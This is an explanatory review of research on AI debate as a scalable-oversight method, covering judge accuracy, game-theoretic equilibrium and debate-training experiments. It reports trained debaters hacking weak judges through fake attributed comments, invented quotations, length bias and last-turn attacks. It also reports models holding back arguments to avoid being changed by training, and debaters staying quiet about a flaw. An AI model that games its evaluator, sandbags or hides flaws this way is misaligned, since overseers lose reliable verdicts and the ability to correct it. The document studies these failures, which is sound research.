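A judge who picks the right side 80% of the time may have already known the answers rather than learned them from the debate. Experimenters therefore compare debate with having the judge answer alone, and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. They also test what happens when debaters become more persuasive. Judges should become more accurate if persuasiveness helps the side arguing for the right answer more than the other side.

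*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) builds on these comparisons. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, it measures how much a method favours truth-telling over deception. This is closer to what matters in the game, because a debater responds to its own score, not the judge's accuracy.

### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each.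 The debaters had no text to show the judges or hide from them. The judges answered before and after the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
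| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's gain from debate is statistically significant, while consultancy produced no gain. However, the people who saw debates started ten percentage points lower, so they had more room to improve. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

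The table also doesn't show that people are better judges than models. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were many more right answers for a debate to overturn than wrong ones to correct. Gemma, a small model, failed more clearly as a judge, because it did much better alone than after being shown both sides.

Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold a false belief about the topic, so that they would have something to unlearn. With that instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions.

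People were right more often when they were confident. Across the debates and group discussions, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. A developer could reward debaters only when the judge is confident, though this would also reward them for making judges overconfident.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

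Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their experiments, a proposer model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees. The proposer and critic each argue for their position, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

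The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. It measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
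| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

Unlike the other two pairs, the first three had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and a judge that checked the critic's objections for itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and found that the judges in the successful pairs had done their own checking in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of cases when only the proposer argued, but in 31% when there was also a critic. When it didn't check, it mostly summarised what it had been told. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used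 the most capable models.

In the successful pairs, debate led judges to approve 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic's first statement was enough to achieve this, and letting the debaters continue changed at most 6% of verdicts.

The judges' accuracy in these pairs was within three points of the critic's. In effect, they checked the critic's opinion and then adopted it. This works well if the critic says what it thinks, which it could do here because it was free to agree and both debaters could win. A critic that wins only when the judge rejects the solution has a reason to object to every solution, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and can use only the content of the objection.

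### Picking the best of many arguments

The critic had no such freedom in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. Its instructions were to attack every solution and never concede. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, wanted to learn what training might do without paying for it, so it chose the best of many arguments instead:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
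2. A weaker model reads each solution with each critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. The critic's side favours the critiques that lower this probability most.
4. The proposer's side favours the solutions that keep the highest probability against those critiques.

This is the maximin calculation from the debate game, applied to a sample of the possible arguments. Some versions also had 20 rebuttals for each critique. The researchers could vary how hard each side searched, for example by choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one.

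The experiments measured how often the chosen solution was correct, not how often the judge was. A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training if it gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

Without a critic, choosing the programs that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but its programs less likely to be correct. Adding a critique removed this effect. A rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy further on programs and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. On the puzzles, optimising against the judge alone had already raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising against a weak judge doesn't always reduce accuracy.

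Using the critic's best critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. The benefit seems to have come from having a critic at all, rather than from the critic trying to win. A follow-up comment on the post found that extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores could be averaged over them. The experiment covered only 28 questions, at about $500 each, and Arcadia Alignment cautioned that the critic's effort might matter more on harder questions or once the proposer had learned to fool an ordinary critic.

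One example shows why it is hard to say whether a critic has helped. A programming problem asks how many steps, on average, a random walker starting in the centre of a tree needs to visit every point. The tree has N branches of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample case. One critic tried two branches of length 1, calculated an answer of 6, and noted that this matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tried the same case and got 4, and the judge's estimate fell to 0.

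Arcadia Alignment describes the second critique as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong in this case, but the right number is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The judge therefore reached the right verdict by relying on a wrong number. A critic could also use a wrong number to attack a correct formula, and this judge, which had to answer in a single word, might fail to detect the error.

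### Stories the judge cannot read

Earlier experiments supported debate more clearly, but they gave the debaters a different kind of advantage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about short stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, significantly more often than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many consultancy errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

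Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and debate again beat consultancy. They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate, because the added skill helped the side with the correct answer more. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said this is exactly what researchers want to see, because the judges' accuracy improves along with the objective that training would optimise.

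*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no hidden text. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. According to Carro and colleagues, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage weakens even for stories once the judge can read the passage.

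The two designs test different games. When the story is hidden, a judge without help knows almost nothing about it, so any relevant quotation is useful. Quotations also work like the true facts in feature debate. A debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it, while its opponent can only quote passages that seem to support the wrong answer. The no-gain theorem therefore doesn't apply.

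When the judge and the debaters can all see the problem, the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal. The judge has to follow the reasoning, and each side can write a plausible-sounding explanation, so the verdict depends much more on whether the judge can check a disputed step. False objections are risky if the judge can work through a counterexample, but not if the judge only summarises the objections. Debate's success with stories the judge can't read is therefore weak evidence about debates over mathematical proofs. For the same reason, a small model's failure as a judge tells us little about how well people would judge.

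### Rhetoric and evidence

A hidden text does not help much if the judge can't tell good evidence from good presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories they hadn't read. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, using jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or repeatedly returning to an early impression.

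These rhetorical rewrites moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The sample was too small to show an effect for any single technique. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved no judge the other way, so an average rhetorical trick would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also select the tricks that work.

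The manipulation helped the rewritten side whether it was right or wrong, which gives debaters a reason to use rhetoric. The experiment doesn't show how accurate judges would be if both debaters used the same tricks, since the effects might cancel out.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In feature debate, by contrast, speaking last was an advantage. The order was fixed for each story here, though, so the culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where that debater spoke first than in the other two. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. That fits the results with quotations, though people who noticed the physical evidence may have been better judges anyway.

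The effect of persuasion on judges' accuracy varies. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, researchers improved debaters' prompts over 15 generations by keeping those that won most often, and judges became more accurate on new questions. The paper calls this relatively weak evidence about optimal play. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models were instructed to resolve a disagreement together, and choosing the most persuasive of up to four arguments barely affected accuracy. Training applies far more pressure than these methods do, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters.

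### What assigned sides leave out

Most of these experiments make one debater defend the wrong answer, which the original game does not. Forcing the debaters to disagree is useful for measuring how well the judge chooses, but it can make debate look better than it is.

Assigning answers hurts consultancy most obviously. If researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems on its own, so the same judge would be right 73.7% of the time if it could defend its own solution as the consultant. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer, which makes their gains from debate more convincing.

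Current models may also be unusually poor at defending falsehoods. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe, although their arguments for the opposite side can be more elaborate and of higher quality. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep its position consistent because they worried that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards agreement. A model trained only to win might be less reluctant to defend falsehoods, which could make its debates harder to judge.

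Results with assigned sides can still say something about the original game. Take Sornwanee's example, in which a question has two possible answers and a coin toss decides the winner if the debaters agree, but let them answer at the same time. If they disagree, the judge picks the true answer with probability p. Debater 1's chances of winning are:

| | Debater 2 gives the true answer | Debater 2 gives the false answer |
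|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 gives the true answer** | ½ | p |
| **Debater 1 gives the false answer** | 1 − p | ½ |

Giving the true answer is the dominant strategy if p, the probability that the judge chooses the right side, is above ½, and giving the false answer is dominant if p is below ½. A judge who is right only 57.6% of the time can therefore be accurate enough to make two debaters always tell the truth, provided that p is 57.6% on every question and both debaters know it.

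But 57.6% is an average over many questions. A judge who is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 25% of the time on the other half has almost the same average. Both debaters would give this judge the false answer on the second half. The important number is the share of questions on which the judge is right more than half the time, but experiments rarely report it.

A large panel's majority vote is right on exactly those questions where most judges would pick the true answer, so majority votes give a rough idea of how common such questions are. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people by voting, 62.5% of the group decisions were right after debate, up from 43.1% before. The groups were too small for a good estimate, but the figure suggests that skilled debaters who knew these judges well would have answered many of the questions falsely.

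Even occasional wrong verdicts could be harmful when debaters have to learn the judge's rule from experience. Lechner and colleagues constructed learning problems in which k wrong verdicts cause every learner to make at least some fixed multiple of d × k mistakes, where d can be any constant above 1. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the long-run rate of mistakes can fall to the rate of those errors, but in learning from debate it may always stay higher.

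## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Even if the judge chooses well enough to make honesty the best strategy, the debaters still have to learn it. The theorems about debate describe best play, but a developer gets whatever strategies training produces. Game theorists have proved that some simple ways of learning lead to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Language models learn differently, and the evidence about them comes from a few experiments, mostly from 2026.

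### Learning with little regret

Suppose two debaters play the same game T times and can change their strategies after each round. A debater's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. If debater 1 plays xₜ and debater 2 plays yₜ in round t, debater 1's regret is

max over σ of [ Σ W(σ, yₜ) ] − Σ W(xₜ, yₜ)

where W is debater 1's chance of winning and the sums run over all T rounds. Dividing by T gives the average regret.

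Take the earlier game in which debater 1 argues A or B while debater 2 argues C or D at the same time. Suppose each debater always makes the argument that would have been best against its opponent's previous one. They then repeat these four rounds forever:

| Round | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0.8 |
| 2 | A | D | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | D | 0.6 |
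| 4 | B | C | 0.4 |

Debater 1 has an average chance of winning of 0.525. It would have averaged 0.55 by always arguing A, so its average regret is 0.025. Debater 2 averages 0.475 and would have averaged 0.55 by always arguing D, so its average regret is 0.075.

If both debaters have an average regret of at most ε over T rounds, their average strategies are within 2ε of equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. To play its average strategy, a debater picks one of the T rounds at random and plays as it did in that round. To prove the bound, let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies, and let w be debater 1's average chance of winning over the T rounds.

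1. A fixed strategy earns the same against ȳ as it would have earned on average against debater 2's actual play. Since debater 1's average regret is at most ε, no strategy earns it more than w + ε against ȳ.
2. Debater 2's gain is debater 1's loss, so by the same reasoning, no strategy of debater 2 can push debater 1 below w − ε when debater 1 plays x̄.
3. When x̄ meets ȳ, debater 1's chance of winning is therefore between w − ε and w + ε. Debater 1 could raise it to w + ε at most, and debater 2 could lower it to w − ε at most, so neither can gain more than 2ε.

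*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a slightly sharper version, in which the sum of the two average regrets replaces 2ε. In the example, this sum is 0.1. Debater 1's average strategy is to argue A or B with equal probability, and debater 2's is to argue C or D with equal probability. Against the other's average strategy, debater 1 could gain 0.025 by always arguing A, and debater 2 could gain 0.075 by always arguing D.

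*Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) measures the distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. For the average strategies it is 0.1, but in the individual rounds it is never below 0.2, and in round 1 it is 0.5. This matters for AI debate because the theorem is about averages, while a developer usually keeps a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. A developer could save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each debate, but that would be an unusual way to deploy a model.

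The debaters in the example never get closer to equilibrium because they respond only to the last round. If each instead responds to everything its opponent has done so far, their average strategies do converge. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) dates this method, called fictitious play, to 1951.

### Too many statements to score

Faster methods keep a score for every possible argument and choose those with higher scores more often. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), such a method reaches an average regret of ε in a number of rounds proportional to (ln N)/ε², where N is the number of arguments. The number of rounds grows very slowly with N. If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is only about 693, so an average regret of 0.1 takes roughly 69,000 rounds and one of 0.01 takes roughly 6.9 million, ignoring constant factors.

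The difficulty is the computation within each round, since a debater can't update 2¹⁰⁰⁰ scores. In his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) said that he had written a book about solving games and that none of its algorithms were useful for this one.

Hazan, Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and Dean Foster explore whether the AI systems themselves could help. They first imagine a debater that can find, in a single step, the best response to everything its opponent has done. Hazan and Koren had already proved that even with this ability, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below ½ in much less than √N steps of computation. Getting within ¼ of the value of a zero-sum game also takes about √N steps in the worst case. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, √N is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Chen and colleagues describe this result as unavoidable regret of order √N, which is a little loose, because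 the limit is on computing time, and regret over T rounds can't exceed T.

A debater that always makes the exact best response is also predictable. Suppose arguments A and B have almost the same record, with A half a point ahead. The debater argues A, and its opponent, expecting this, gives a reply that beats A but would have lost to B. Now B is half a point ahead, so the debater argues B and loses in the same way. It loses every round, although it would have won half of them by always arguing A.

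To fix this, the debater adds a random bonus to each argument's record and chooses the argument with the highest total. If the bonuses are usually much larger than half a point, the opponent can't predict the choice, and the debater wins about half the time. Chen and colleagues use an older theorem that bounds this method's expected regret after T rounds by a constant times √(T ln N). The average regret is then at most about √((ln N)/T), so 69,000 rounds are again enough for an average regret of about 0.1 when N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the debater no longer has to keep a score for every argument.

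However, the theorem assumes that the debater can find the best total in a single step. The debater could add the bonuses itself if the list of arguments were short, but with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments it has to account for a separate random bonus for each without listing them. A language model that picks its words at random does something that looks similar, but there is no proof that this has the same effect. Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical".

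Chen and colleagues tested the idea loosely by adding noise to debates between language models. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 questions about long passages, and a third copy, which couldn't read the passages, judged the debates. One version added random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities that the judge gave each debater after each of up to five rounds. In another, the debaters picked their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. A third version did both. All three led to more correct verdicts than debates without noise, and the combination did best (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test).

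This result is almost no evidence for or against the theorem. Nobody trained the debaters or measured their regret, and a p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence when there were three versions to compare with the original. The theorem also wouldn't guarantee anything for such short debates, because after five rounds with N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, √((ln N)/T) is about 12, and average regret can never be more than 1.

### Debaters that learned from their own debates

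Developers who train language models instead have the model write several arguments and the judge score the results, then adjust the model's weights so that the higher-scoring arguments become more likely. No theorem guarantees that this leads to equilibrium.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, after an attempt by Radhakrishnan the year before had not made judges significantly more accurate. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and taught it the debate format with transcripts of earlier debates. The model then debated copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech, recorded how confident the judge ended up in the debater's answer, and trained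 the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints and 82.5% against the version that had only learned the format. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. Consultants trained in the same study convinced the judge more often as training went on but did not make it more accurate. By the end of training, the debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

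The debaters won by presenting evidence rather than by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Verdicts were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The experiment therefore supports training debaters, but it barely tests the idea that refutation makes lying a losing strategy. It also assigned the answers, so the model could not learn which answer to give.

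### Mathematics before a weaker judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of debaters that choose their own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* takes its title from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict serves as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to get a high reward without doing the task well. The game has four steps:

1. Alice writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem and gives a final answer.
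2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's payoff is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob with different instructions and learns from both roles. Each can reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout training. On its own, it solves about two-thirds of the problems. The debater starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it. The experiment used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in comparison runs that rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

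| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. This gain was only two points, and Bob's effect after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak with Bob but fell without him, even as her reward kept rising. Without Bob, she also learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

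The researchers measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily without Bob and stayed high for much longer with him. Delaying the decline is useful when nobody has the correct answers, because a developer then can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

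The comparison calls for some caution. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of the rate used without Bob. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks in the debate runs over the same number of steps. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it is harder to see how it would raise the peak. Running the version without Bob at the same slow rate would settle this. The paper also gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

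The study also tested simpler remedies. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two of her solutions side by side. Making her write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. That conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's experiment on choosing the best of many arguments, in which an ordinary critic helped about as much as one selected to win. The results may differ because Alice has time during training to learn how to get past a critic that never changes.

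### When the critic wins too easily

Debate did not work in this study until the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In their first runs, his critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. The DeepMind team's shorter account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This probably happened because she could no longer learn from the verdicts. If Bob always wins, her payoff is close to 0 whether her answer is right or wrong.

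The researchers attribute Bob's dominance to the advantage of speaking last. This advantage is larger when the judge can't tell a detailed objection from a long one.

Alice trained successfully with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and a penalty for each word over the limit. With 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The limits don't apply to Bob's private reasoning, so he can still search thoroughly for errors, but he may not have room to explain a subtle one.

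Because of the penalties, the payoffs no longer always add up to 1. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the payoffs miss a constant total by at most δ, two players with average regret ε have average strategies within 2(ε + δ) of equilibrium, so small departures do limited harm. A word limit has a larger effect by removing strategies. The successful runs are evidence about a game in which Bob can't write long critiques, and the failed runs suggest that the outcome is much worse without the limit.

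Another way to restore the balance is to let Alice reply. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to exploit this judge quickly when she played alone, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when she could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, her accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and a critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

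The arguments were less impressive. Before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice answered with accusations in capital letters. The DeepMind team accepts this to some extent, because only Alice's first solution matters to the user. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. On this view, Bob's lies do no harm as long as a correct solution still earns Alice more than an incorrect one.

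### The same game with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on a similar game at about the same time and got a more worrying result. Their debaters also improved at mathematics, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The critic wrote harsh, emotional attacks on every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked right and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

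The solutions could improve while the judge got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic has learned to pressure it into rejecting solutions, it accepts 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge now wrongly rejects many more correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.25 more on average than a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to get the answer right. If the critic improves further and both acceptance rates fall to 0, that incentive disappears. The results of Wells and colleagues and the collapse in DeepMind's first runs may therefore be two stages of the same process.

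The DeepMind researchers suggest that the two studies differ mainly because the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy. Before training, the model could solve most of them and the judge could mark most solutions correctly. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited each debater's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the model worse at mathematics and left it something to learn. Easy problems could well encourage spurious critiques. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that only points out real errors can win at most 5% of its debates. A nearly perfect judge also leaves little for a critic to add, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

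But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic took over in the same way on harder problems when it could write as much as it wanted. Wells and colleagues also used two judges. The stronger was the same model as the debaters before training and was nearly perfect at the start. The weaker, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had much more room to improve with a good critic, but critics exploited it faster and more severely.

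Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, under which the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects a solution. DeepMind's game with one solution and one critique has both features, yet its judge stayed reliable. So these rules aren't enough to cause the problem on their own, though they may be necessary for it.

Differences in critique length and judge strength fit the results better. A message of 768 tokens is roughly 500 words, several times DeepMind's highest limit. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge, Bob turned to bluffing and the judge became less reliable, even with the word limit. But the two studies also differ in many other ways, including the models, the problems and the training method, and nobody has yet changed only the length limit and the judge in either set-up. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which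 discusses both studies, describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

### How close the debaters came

The DeepMind runs show that training moves debaters towards what the payoffs reward, even against their instructions. In one version, Bob was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but conceding earned him little reward, and by the end he rarely did it and behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. In another experiment, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed this by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. She soon learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before.

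It is harder to tell whether the debaters got close to equilibrium, because the win rate also stays stable when both players improve at the same speed. Each version of Alice therefore debated versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and each version of Bob did the same with Alice. If Alice is still learning, her later versions should do better than her earlier ones against the same Bob. They did until about 40% of the way through training, while Bob improved until about 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling like the debaters who argue A, B, C and D.

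This is good evidence that learning slowed down, but two players can also stop improving far from equilibrium. Guan and Hou saw little change in the rewards of their small models because the prover had hardly learned anything. DeepMind's models clearly did learn, but the researchers compared only checkpoints that were 5% of the training run apart. A slow cycle would cause small differences between neighbouring checkpoints, which noise could hide. Alice and Bob also share one set of weights, so neither can change alone. An update that improves Bob's critiques may also change Alice's solutions, possibly for the worse.

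A follow-up experiment suggests that Bob stopped improving well before he reached the limit of his ability. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Bob could recognise errors that he couldn't get the judge to accept. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

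The most serious gap in the evidence concerns strategies the debaters never tried. A model learns only from arguments it produces. If a certain critique would always defeat Alice, but Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of writing it in each attempt, he has less than a 10% chance of finding it in 100,000 attempts. Until he does, the debate looks the same as one in which no such critique exists.

Training also finds some strategies much more easily than others. In the DeepMind study, a model that learned from the judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on its training problems, while a model that learned from correct answers showed a much larger drop. The study's explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. When the training data was cut to a fifth, reward hacking set in even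 sooner. So if the judge has a weakness, a debater is likely to find it before finding the better mathematics that would also win.

Debaters might even avoid some strategies on purpose. A model could hold back its best arguments to keep training from changing it, and training can't reinforce arguments it never writes. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters disposed to hold back improved more slowly when the judge was weaker and when debates were longer. For this reason, the safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires evidence that debaters wouldn't gain much by exploring further.

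One way to look for such evidence is to freeze Alice at the end of training, train a new Bob only to beat her, and repeat this from several different starting points. Any gain over the old Bob is a lower bound on the duality gap. The cross-play check is a weaker version of this test because its opponents come from the same training run and have learned similar strategies. A stronger version would also drop the word limit. DeepMind's first runs suggest that Bob would then gain a great deal, at least until someone finds a judge that isn't swayed by the length of critiques.

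## Whether the payoffs must be strictly opposed and the players only two

In DeepMind's training runs, Bob lost reward for every word over his limit and Alice didn't gain it, so the game was no longer exactly zero-sum. The word limit seems to have done more good than harm. Other changes to the payoffs, or adding a third debater, can give the debaters a reason to protect each other.

### Changes that leave best play alone

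Adding a constant to a debater's payoffs, or doubling them all, never changes what it should do. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) cites a proof that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with changes of this kind. A two-player game is strictly competitive if no change of strategies can help both players or hurt both. Tossing a coin for the speaking order is also harmless, because the payoffs have the same total either way.

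A debater's best replies also stay the same if it receives a bonus that depends only on its opponent's strategy. Tewolde (2021) shows in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that, of all the ways to recalculate each payoff from its old value, only rescaling and bonuses of this kind leave the equilibria of every game unchanged.

This result is easy to misapply to debate, where a strategy includes a reply to everything the other side might say. Suppose a developer paid Alice for each word Bob wrote. Although the bonus is calculated only from Bob's words, it also depends on Alice's arguments, because they affect which of his replies he gives. She would therefore have a reason to provoke long ones.

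### Keeping quiet about a flaw

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example of a harmful change from Kovařík, who co-wrote the work on feature debate. Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by five percentage points, but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge so much that the debate is inconclusive.

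Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and Bob wins 60% of the time if he says nothing. If he mentions the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused and Bob doesn't win. Otherwise, he wins 65% of the time. His overall chance of winning after mentioning the flaw is therefore 0.9 × 65% = 58.5%.

| | Bob wins | Alice wins | Inconclusive | Bob's payoff if inconclusive debates are draws | Bob's payoff if both debaters lose them |
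|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob keeps quiet** | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Bob exposes the flaw** | 58.5% | 31.5% | 10% | 0.635 | 0.585 |

Bob should expose the flaw in Alice's proposal if a draw is worth ½ to each debater, but keep quiet if both lose when the debate is inconclusive. Alice also prefers his silence, but the judge then accepts her flawed proposal 40% of the time instead of 31.5%.

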